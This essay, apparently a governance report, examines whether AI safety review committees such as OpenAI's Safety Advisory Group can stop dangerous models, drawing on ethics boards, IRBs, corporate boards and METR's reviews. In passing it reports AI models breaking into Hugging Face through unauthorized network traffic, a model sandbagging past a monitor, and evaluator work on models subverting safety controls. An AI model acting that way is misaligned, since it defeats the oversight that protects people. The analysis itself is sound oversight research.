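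The SAG or the SSC may have objected and persuaded the chief executive to make these decisions, which would mean that their advice has real influence. Or the chief executive may already have been worried, and the committees made little difference. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Axon's eight-to-four vote

In spring 2022 Axon, the Taser company discussed earlier, asked its ethics board about a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use them only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted eight to four against even this trial, and the vote count is public.

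In a joint statement that June, the members who later resigned said they had understood that Axon might go ahead anyway, so the board had also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need. Advisers often face this dilemma, because a flat "no" may lose them any influence over how the project proceeds, while a list of conditions can look like permission. The board did both, and had begun a public report on the proposal.

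On May 24, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones to stop mass shootings. The new plan went far beyond the one the board had rejected: it would put the drones in schools and other public places and connect them to surveillance cameras. According to the joint statement, members pleaded with the company before the announcement to pull back, but Axon went ahead. Within days, nine of the eleven members then on the board had resigned, and Axon had paused the project.

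The Axon vote is the best real example for people who think the power to overrule matters more than the vote. Axon paid the members little, they were willing to object, and two-thirds of those voting did. A secret ballot could hardly have produced a clearer result, but the vote made no difference to the announcement.

Axon bypassed its board's vote rather than directly overruling it. The board had rejected a police trial, and the company then announced a different and larger scheme without a proper review. Nine people resigned, although only eight had voted against the trial, which suggests that the bypass mattered in itself. OpenAI's rule against filibusters allows something similar, because leadership can decide without the SAG's participation.

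The resignations had more effect than the vote, but the vote probably made them more effective. Members could point to a clear recommendation from a few weeks earlier, so Axon could not easily call the dispute a misunderstanding. SAG members probably could not use the same tactic, because resigning would cost them a salary and perhaps equity, not just a small fee.

Google's external AI council of 2019 is a less useful case than Axon's, although people often mention the two together. Google announced the council's eight members in late March and dissolved it in early April, after employees protested against some of the members, above all the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council never judged a project, so its failure is not evidence of whether Google would have followed its advice.

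### Who supplies the committee's information

Even a committee with a binding vote will approve a dangerous model if nobody tells it about the danger. The chance that the report reveals the problem is *i* in the calculation above, and most of the people who determine it are staff the committee doesn't manage.

Since OpenAI split up its Preparedness team in August 2026, the SAG has depended on several research leaders for evidence that one team used to assemble.

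Placing risk specialists closer to the people building a model could make the evidence better or worse. They may notice problems sooner. But a separate team can hold every kind of risk to the same standard, and its members don't have to criticize their immediate colleagues' work. A research leader with other duties may also give an awkward test result less time than someone whose whole job is to look for such results.

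So far there is little sign that bad news has stopped reaching the people who decide. The Astra system card, published only weeks after the reorganization, reported that the monitor failed to catch deliberate underperformance, which was presumably an unwelcome finding for OpenAI. But staff had probably done much of the work for the card under the old arrangement, so it is weak evidence about later reports.

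The incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face better illustrates how much depends on the staff. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations found that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the models' unauthorized network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. During those two months, the SAG would have had nothing to vote on, whatever its voting method and with or without a veto.

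### Whether anyone has used the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to use this capacity. By this definition, a group that can only recommend, warn or publish, such as the SAG, doesn't have control, even if its members are fearless.

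They want every AI company to say publicly who inside it can stop a model, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An adequate answer must name the person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company must also show that someone has used the power to stop a model or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

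The last requirement is the most original. A power that nobody has ever used may fail when it is needed, because its holder may be afraid to use it or may not know how. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, a bank that collapsed in 2023. The Swiss regulator had voiced concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. OpenAI's board could be in a similar position, since its power to reverse a launch exists on paper but there is no public example of the board using it.

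OpenAI would pass only part of this test. The framework has a date and makes the chief executive responsible for the final decision, but it lets the chief executive designate someone else. In its published accounts of the Astra release, the company doesn't say who signed off or how often leadership has accepted, changed or rejected the SAG's advice. OpenAI has stopped things, as the August pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra show, but there is no public case of someone other than leadership stopping something that leadership wanted to do.

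A company could satisfy the requirement too easily, for instance by halting a minor project and announcing that the stop works. The authors anticipate part of this problem and warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either careful supervision or poor work earlier on. They consider the most informative number to be how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed.

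The paper's evidence is mostly historical analogy, including fifty older mechanisms such as vetoes, juries and quarantine, and its authors concede that these are "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The paper argues persuasively that an untested power deserves suspicion, but it does not measure how much safer a company becomes when someone can overrule its decisions.

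### What it costs to overrule a recorded objection

People who care about the vote can reasonably reply that leaders with the power to overrule advice may still find it hard to do so. A chief executive who ignores a worried remark in a meeting risks very little, but if she rejects a written recommendation, she may have to defend that choice to the board, to her staff, and perhaps to a court after a disaster.

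OpenAI's rules create some of these drawbacks to overruling the SAG. Employees can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation, so an overruling could become widely known inside the company. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments. A chief executive who launched against the SAG's advice would have to either mention that advice or leave it out, and leaving it out could look terrible later.

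Suppose the chief executive's gain from a launch is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she overrules an objection whenever the gain is larger than the penalty for overruling. If the penalty is 30, she accepts 30% of objections. If a record that the board will read raises the penalty to 80, she accepts 80%. In the earlier table, the chance that a bold committee stops a dangerous model rises from 22% to 58%, although nobody's formal powers have changed.

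On this view, the vote determines whether the committee objects at all, and the count affects how hard the objection is to ignore. Most chief executives would find it easier to explain overruling a committee that split five to four than a unanimous one. Pressure that reduces nine objections to five could therefore lead to a launch even though a majority still objects.

Leadership faces serious consequences for overruling the SAG only if the board finds out. The SSC can ask for reports, but the framework doesn't require leadership to tell the committee each time it rejects the SAG's advice. Since the record doesn't have to show how members split, the directors might read that the SAG recommended release with extra monitoring and never learn that four members had wanted to stop it. Requiring leadership to report every overruling, with the vote count, would be a much smaller change than the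 one the Future of Life Institute wants, and leadership would still make the final decision.

Such a record would give a chief executive a new reason to pressure the committee, since the easiest way to deal with an embarrassing objection is to make sure nobody writes it down. She could tell members before they vote what she hopes to hear, and would never have to overrule anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the record names whoever overrode a warning, but the challengers' names stay with an independent supervisor and out of the public summary, so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it.

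## What a high approval rate shows

Outsiders judging a review committee usually have little more than its verdicts to go on, and on many committees nearly all the verdicts are approvals. A committee can be right to approve nearly everything it votes on, because teams may withdraw or change weak projects after reviewers complain, before any vote takes place. Critics instead take the approvals as a sign that the members can't or won't object.

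### Two committees with the same approval rate

Suppose teams propose 100 projects, of which 60 are safe enough and 40 are too risky. A sound committee reads the proposals early and tells the teams its concerns. The teams drop 20 of the risky projects, fix 16, and bring the last 4 to a vote unchanged, and the committee rejects those 4. A captive committee, which serves the teams it is supposed to check, asks for no changes beforehand. All 100 projects come to a vote, and it rejects only the 5 that nobody could defend.

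| | Sound committee | Captive committee |
|---|---|---|
| Risky projects withdrawn before the vote | 20 | 0 |
| Risky projects fixed before the vote | 16 | 0 |
| Projects voted on | 80 | 100 |
| Rejections | 4 | 5 |
| Approvals | 76 | 95 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| False approvals | 0 | 35 |

The two committees differ in the 36 risky projects that were dropped or fixed because of the sound committee's questions. None of those appears as a "no" vote, so the committees look equally strict from their votes alone. Such cases may become rarer over time, as teams learn what the committee won't accept and stop proposing it.

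A low approval rate doesn't rule out approval bias either. If 80 of the 100 projects were too risky and a committee approved 40, at least half of its approvals would be false, even though it rejected most of the projects.

### How research-ethics boards decide

Medical research has a much longer record of such review than AI does. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. Most IRBs belong to universities, so their members often judge colleagues' work, as the members of OpenAI's SAG do. Others are independent businesses that charge sponsors a fee for each review.

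Federal rules for IRBs are far more specific about who decides, and how, than anything AI companies have published about their own committees. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, explains that a board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a nonscientist. The regulations also require at least one member with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest can't take part in the review, except to give information the board requests.

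When the full board meets, more than half the members must be present, including a nonscientist, and a study needs approval from a majority of those present. The minutes must show how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, but they don't have to show how each member voted. They must also give the reasons for any rejection or required change and summarize the disputed points. If the board rejects a study, the institution's leaders can't approve it. The SAG can't overrule OpenAI's chief executive in this way.

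Some of the rules raise the approval rate however strict the members are. A single experienced member can review many low-risk studies through a faster procedure. That member can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject one. A board that rejects a study also has to explain why and let the researcher respond, so a rejection can turn into a round of revisions.

Boards must keep these records but don't have to publish them, so there is no reliable national figure for how often they approve, require changes or reject. Research on individual boards has generally found that they rarely reject proposals outright but often ask for changes, many of them to the consent form. This pattern matches the sound committee in the table, but it could equally come from boards that correct the wording and miss the danger, which is roughly what happened at a board in Colorado.

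### The fake study

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested the system undercover between January 2008 and March 2009. Its investigators invented a medical company, a researcher with a forged résumé and medical license, and a surgical product called Adhesiabloc. In the proposed study, a liter of it would be poured into a woman's abdomen after surgery to help her heal. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reported that the investigators had copied a real product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had pulled from the market. The invented version matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices.

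The investigators sent the study to three independent IRBs. They had found the boards online and picked ones that asked for relatively little initial paperwork. All contact was by email or fax.

Two of the boards objected strongly. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application, but there were none. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark his incisions, and when and where the work would take place. The investigators lacked the expertise to invent good answers, so they withdrew the study from both. When Kutz's team phoned afterward, an employee of one board called the study "junk". A member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and that his colleagues had voted unanimously to reject it.

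The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved it by seven votes to none without seeing the animal results. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". Coast had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, so it decided that no further risk assessment was necessary. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance.

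Coast first gave conditional approval and told the company to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators did this using medical information from the internet, and the board then voted unanimously to approve the study. In a simple count of decisions, this would look like a review that improved the study before approval, but the revision simplified the description of the device without making the device any less dangerous.

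The same kind of count might make the two stricter boards look less strict than they were. Because the company withdrew, a count of completed applications could leave out the boards' objections.

### What one test can prove

Before the test, Coast had reviewed 356 proposals over five years and rejected one. That record was almost no evidence that Coast was lax, because a careful board that fixed problems early could have had the same one. Coast's approval of the fake study is much stronger evidence. Suppose an observer starts out thinking Coast is equally likely to be careful or lax, and that a careful board would approve such a study 5% of the time and a lax one 80% of the time. After the approval, the observer should think it 94% likely that Coast is lax. These percentages are guesses, but fairly large changes to them would not alter the conclusion.

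The test is much weaker evidence about IRBs in general. Even if GAO had drawn the three boards at random, one approval among three would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the underlying approval rate. GAO instead chose boards with light paperwork, and such boards may well be laxer than average.

The result also does not show why Coast's members voted as they did, since a captive board and an incompetent one would both have failed. They may have wanted to keep a paying customer, they may have been careless, or each may have assumed that someone else had checked the FDA claim.

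Coast complained of fraud. CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* gave the company's account that it discovered the deception itself on March 6, 2009, and then met its duty to report it. Review boards have to trust applicants to some extent, and none of the three questioned the forged résumé or license. But the stricter boards didn't need to spot a forgery, because they asked for evidence that the device was safe and there was none.

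GAO's investigators also set up a fake IRB with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. Applicants who can choose among boards need only one to approve their study. If three boards each have an independent one-in-three chance of approving a bad study, the chance that at least one approves it is about 70%. A team inside an AI company normally can't choose among boards, but leaders who choose a committee's members have a similar power over the outcome.

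According to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, the FDA found that Coast had broken several rules meant to protect research subjects. Coast agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

Fourteen years after the test, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the federal agencies overseeing IRBs still hadn't assessed how well IRB review protects people. The agencies had no validated way to measure this, and because a board is only one of several protections, it is hard to tell which one prevented an injury. The country had about 2,300 IRBs. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year, so visiting each one once would take about 17 years. The health department's research-protection office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year.

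Those inspections check whether boards follow the regulations. A board can have a quorum, a nonscientist and perfect minutes and still approve something dangerous. GAO recommended that the agencies find ways to measure boards' effectiveness, and the health department agreed. AI companies are in a worse position because they have far fewer reviews to learn from and no common rules for recording them.

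### What happens in boardrooms before the vote

Researchers rarely get to see what committee members object to before a vote. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) is an exception. It uses full minutes, which record what each person said, from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 board committee meetings, from one year at each company between 2007 and 2009.

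The directors almost always did what management wanted. On average across the companies, they voted against management's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and partly departed from it in another 1.5%, about one decision in forty altogether. On business matters the figure was 1%. At least one director voted differently from the rest, or abstained, in 3.3% of decisions. Management offered more than one option about 1% of the time.

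Government ministers, not the chief executives, appointed these directors, although the numbers would fit a captive board very well. The directors' reappointment didn't in practice depend on how they or the company performed, and most received only $185 to $350 a meeting. Near-total agreement with management can evidently arise without large fees or an invitation from the person under review, so finding it at an AI company would be weak evidence that either caused it. However, the chief executive attended virtually every meeting, so the directors rarely voted without him present.

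The directors were also more active than their votes suggest. They asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted differently from management. In one company, directors privately told a struggling chief executive that they no longer thought he was the right person, and he found another job. The public announcement thanked him for his contribution. A count of votes would not include this intervention, though it may have been the most important thing the board did that year.

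But discussion before a vote doesn't always improve the proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that each thought the chief executive's budget was much too large. One demanded cuts, and the minutes show a disagreement. At the other company, the chief executive replied that meddling with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved the budget unchanged. Their vote counts as agreement with management, although they had objected.

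It isn't enough for defenders of a committee with a high approval rate to show that its members settle disagreements before voting, because reviewers may settle them by dropping their objections. The defenders also need to show that projects changed in response to those objections.

Some decisions were effectively settled before directors voted. When one company had to replace a major partner, its chief executive chose the new one and informed the board, which approved only the legal papers, two meetings later. An AI company's committee could have a high approval rate for the same reason if members saw a model only after leaders had promised it to customers.

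Eleven state-linked companies are a small and unusual sample, and the minutes leave out private conversations. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think the pattern holds more widely because interviews with directors of large American companies found the same reluctance to confront the chief executive. Ordinary business decisions also differ from safety reviews, because a board hires a chief executive to make most of them and so has good reason to defer, whereas a risk committee exists to question the people who want to proceed.

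### When an outsider agrees with the verdict

One way to check a committee that always approves is to give its evidence to someone else. Anthropic has done this with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR reviews Anthropic's written risk reports, not its votes or meetings, but the reviews show whether outsiders who read the company's case reach the same conclusion.

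In five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed every time that the risk was low or very low. The reviews are much more critical than this 100% agreement rate might suggest.

The first concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that the models might take on their own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at very low but not negligible, and Anthropic published it with METR's review and an internal review by two named employees. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably it could monitor the models. Anthropic answered METR's questions with more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions, so the final versions show less disagreement than there had been.

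The clearest case came in early 2026. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that this model and its weaker ones posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

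METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion.

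A reviewer in METR's position would struggle with a simple yes-or-no vote. Voting yes would hide a serious fault in the argument, while voting no would suggest that the model was dangerous, which METR didn't believe. If members of an AI company's committee often face the same choice, a run of unanimous approvals could conceal many such objections.

The fault matters even when the verdict is right, because the company may use the same argument for its next model. METR also reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and called several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident in the low rating if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a committee deciding before release doesn't have.

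By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, pointed out. In their October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with the new rating as a best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Agreement based on limited capability won't last, since each new model is more capable than the one before.

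In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree on the overall risk and still disagree about whether a warning should have been triggered.

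METR's agreement makes it less likely that Anthropic's internal verdicts were badly wrong, but it isn't fully independent evidence. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR could easily have missed whatever the report left out. Anthropic could also veto the review's publication, although it redacted nothing and METR kept all its conclusions. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers have to trust METR's account of how strong that evidence was, much as they have to trust a company's account of what its committee thought.

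### Telling a sound committee from a captive one

A record of what happened before each vote would help most and take little effort. The company would keep the first version of every proposal, the reviewers' requests, the team's answers, any withdrawal and the version the committee approved. For GPT-6 Astra, the record could show whether the SAG asked for the extra monitoring and the limits on early access, or whether leadership had already decided on them.

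Somebody would have to judge whether the changes mattered, because counting them isn't enough, as Coast's consent form shows. A team that knew about the count could also leave easy faults in its first draft for reviewers to find. A better measure would be the difference in risk that an outside expert sees between the first version and the approved one. In the example with 100 projects, the sound committee's record would show 16 risky projects made safe and 20 abandoned, and the captive committee's would show no projects of either kind.

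Planted test cases would give more direct evidence. An AI company could put a flaw into a real Safeguards Report, for example by leaving out a failed monitoring test, and see whether anyone asks about it. Someone outside the committee would reveal the flaw before the decision became final. Altering a real report would be easier than inventing a whole model, because the company's reviewers know which models exist.

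A handful of such tests could help distinguish a sound committee from a captive one. Suppose the sound committee catches 90% of planted flaws and the captive one catches 40%. Over five tests, the sound committee has a 92% chance of catching at least four, and the captive one has a 9% chance. Hundreds of ordinary verdicts might not distinguish them at all, as was the case with Coast's 356 proposals.

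A failed test still wouldn't show whether members lacked skill or courage. To find out, the company could plant similar flaws in reviews with different stakes. If members flag the flaws in a minor update but not in a launch the chief executive badly wants, pressure is the more likely explanation. If they don't flag them in either, they probably need more expertise or time.

The tests also need an agreed right answer, which AI safety often lacks. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so two good reviewers could disagree about a planted warning sign. For now, the tests would work best with clearer faults, such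 as a missing result, a miscounted survey answer or an unchecked claim.

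## Whether choosing the reviewers changes the verdict

A company can influence a verdict before the reviewers meet by picking people who already agree with it. Once appointed, a reviewer may also favor the company because she feels she owes something to the person who chose her, or because she wants another term, even if she feels no loyalty. A critic of OpenAI's SAG could suspect selection, loyalty and the hope of reappointment together.

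Comparing invited reviewers with other reviewers doesn't show whether the invited ones were already lenient or became lenient after joining. Suppose reviewers picked by lottery object to 60% of unsafe models and invited ones object to 40%. Any of three explanations could produce this 20-point gap. The company may have invited people who would have objected to 40% even as outsiders. It may have invited typical people, who became more lenient once they had a seat to keep. Or it may have invited unusually strict experts, who would have objected to 70% as outsiders and softened by 30 points after joining.

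The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If the cause is selection, somebody else has to choose the reviewers, and changing the length of their terms will have no effect. If the cause is loyalty, it may be enough for someone other than the person who wants the launch to make the appointments. A single non-renewable term removes reviewers' hope of reappointment but not their gratitude for being appointed.

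Better evidence would follow the same people over time. A company could ask candidates to judge an old case before it appoints anyone, which would show whether it selects people for their views. Researchers could check whether a reviewer objects more often after the person who appointed her has left, or during her final term. Choosing reviewers by lottery would remove selection altogether. An experiment with pollution auditors in India came close to this, but it also changed how the auditors were paid.

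### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Nobody has run such tests on AI reviewers, but economists have tried to answer the same question for company directors. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured co-option, the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Their sample covered large American companies from 1996 to 2010, and on average a little under half the directors were co-opted.

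On boards with more co-option, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. They were paid more, though their pay was not more closely tied to performance, and their companies invested more. Directors with no business or family ties to the company, who usually count as independent, were not all equally strict. The share of directors who were independent and had also joined before the chief executive predicted close supervision better than the ordinary count of independent directors.

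Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, studied social ties between directors and chief executives at about a hundred of the largest American companies from 1996 to 2005. They checked whether each director and the chief executive shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic field or an industry, or knew each other through another director. Two or more of these links counted as a social tie. By the usual definition, 87% of boards were independent, but the share fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim stopped counting directors with social ties as independent. Companies with boards that met the stricter definition paid their chief executives less, tied that pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace them when results were poor.

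The main objection is that companies don't choose their boards at random. A chief executive who has done well for ten years will have seen many directors join and leave, will earn a lot, and will probably keep the job after a bad year, even if no director feels grateful. Coles and colleagues therefore took account of how long each chief executive had served. They also used a rule change in the early 2000s, when American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Some companies then had to add directors whether or not the chief executive wanted them, and the pattern persisted.

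This answers only part of the objection, because the rule forced those companies to appoint somebody but they still decided whom. Hwang and Kim relied more on statistical adjustment for differences such as company size and performance, but this adjustment can't account for differences nobody measured.

Fracassi and Tate (2012) give a better answer in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*. They found that more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors they already had ties to, which is direct evidence of selection. They then looked at what happened when directors died or retired, since a death changes the number of ties on a board for reasons unrelated to the company's plans. Ties to the chief executive lowered the company's value, especially when the chief executive faced few other checks.

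None of these results separates loyalty from agreement. Two people who studied engineering at the same university may judge a proposal alike because they learned the same way of thinking about it, even if they have never met, and in that case the director isn't doing anyone a favor.

*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2016) studies Chinese listed companies, where dissent by independent directors became public. Directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them was gone. Dissent was also concentrated in the 60 days before the director or the chair left. Selection alone can't easily explain this, because the same person with the same opinions became more willing to object. But a serious quarrel could have caused both the dissent and the departure. It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from fading loyalty and how much from having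 no prospect of another term.

There is also a respectable case for friendly boards. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) point out that a chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice but also gives them more grounds to interfere, and so may withhold information from a strict board. Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions*, found support for this in how investors reacted to takeovers. Social ties between the chief executive and directors were associated with better reactions where the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and with worse ones where the chief executive most needed monitoring.

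The same trade-off could arise at the SAG. If staff reveal 90% of serious problems to a friendly committee that objects to half of what it sees, the committee objects to 45% of all serious problems. If staff reveal only 60% to a strict committee that objects to 80% of what it sees, the total rises only to 48%. A company that appoints stricter reviewers without guaranteeing their access to test results may therefore gain very little.

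Still, the board studies probably support the critics more than the defenders. A risk committee's main job is to monitor rather than advise, and Schmidt found that ties do harm where monitoring matters. But the outcomes differ. Firing a chief executive is more personal than delaying a model, so directors might find it much easier to vote for a delay.

### Outside members on research-ethics boards

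A common remedy is to keep the invited insiders and add an outsider. American IRBs have long had to include one, but researchers who recorded their meetings found that the outside members often say little.

Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) analyzed institutional review board meetings in *The Silent Majority*, at eight of the 25 American academic medical centers with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. The chair and the members assigned to present a study did most of the talking about it, and everyone else contributed little. Lidz and colleagues (2012) found in *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* that community members, who come from outside the institution, took a smaller part in reviews than other members did.

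Part of the reason may be that people disagree about what these members are for. Klitzman (2012) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members for *Institutional Review Board Community Members*. They differed over whether a community member should speak for the neighborhood, for research subjects or for people without scientific training. It is hard to object confidently when you don't know whose objections you are supposed to raise and the person across the table is an expert on the disease.

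Speaking time is only a rough guide to influence. A researcher may write a clearer consent form because a nonscientist will read it, and the recording wouldn't show that. Measuring influence properly would require giving the same proposals to boards with and without outside members, which these studies didn't do. But the rule about outside members also applied to Coast IRB, which voted unanimously to approve GAO's fake surgical product.

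The Candilis result does suggest a simple improvement. If the people who present a case do most of the talking, an outsider who sits on the panel but has nothing to present will probably say little. An AI company that wanted an outsider to influence the review could have that person present the evidence on safeguards, with enough time and staff to prepare.

### Who is left to invite

Opinions about risk affect who stays at an AI company as well as who applies. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would object to a rushed launch. If 20% of these doubters leave each year but only 5% of everyone else does, and the company hires nobody new, doubters will fall from 30% of the staff to 20% after three years. The chance that nine reviewers picked by lottery include no doubters rises from 4% to 13%, even though nobody has changed their mind and no leader has handpicked a reviewer.

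Some people leave over safety. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what Coxon considered irresponsible AI development. Such a resignation may do more good than staying, but it leaves one fewer doubter who could serve on a review committee.

Companies can also remove people. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings showed the danger of letting companies supervise themselves. Whatever OpenAI's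 reasons were, the remaining staff may conclude that being difficult could put their jobs at risk.

Selection also works in the other direction. AI companies hire many people because those people worry about AI, and some stay because they think they can do more from inside. The numbers above would be quite different if doubters stayed longest, and the companies haven't published anything that would show whether they do.

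### The assessors OpenAI let in

In principle, outside assessors avoid this kind of selection. On September 12, 2026, after the details of the Hugging Face break-in became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

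Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest stay with a published length, in which six people spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, although he thought all four groups were good choices.

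Depending on the task, OpenAI gives the assessors unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers, which is far more than outsiders normally see. This access could matter a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

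But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

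That rule about conversations is a serious limitation, because an employee with bad news may not want the company to know she is passing it on. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

The terms on publication are better than they used to be. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Under the new terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Transluce controls its own report, although it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may well be the most capable ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out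 what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

The best provision in Transluce's agreement is that its complete, unredacted findings go to the SSC. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access. The directors will therefore have at least one account of OpenAI's testing that management didn't write, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't guarantee them.

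Selection, loyalty and the hope of another invitation can also affect outside assessors. OpenAI chose the organizations and must approve each person Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are ordinary reasons to turn someone away, but a company could also use them to exclude a reviewer it disliked. Apart from covering computing costs and providing equipment and a place to work, OpenAI does not pay Transluce, which should limit gratitude. The hope of another invitation is harder to remove. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details, so OpenAI will be deciding how much to show Transluce next time while Transluce writes its first report.

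So far this hasn't kept the assessors quiet. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". An organization that cared only about its next invitation would not have said that publicly. But complaining about access is easier than calling a client's model dangerous, and none of the four assessors has yet had to publish a verdict from the pilot.

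### What would count as independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, had set out its own terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) two months before the pilots began. More than a hundred people signed the document, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the head of Transluce, Jacob Steinhardt.

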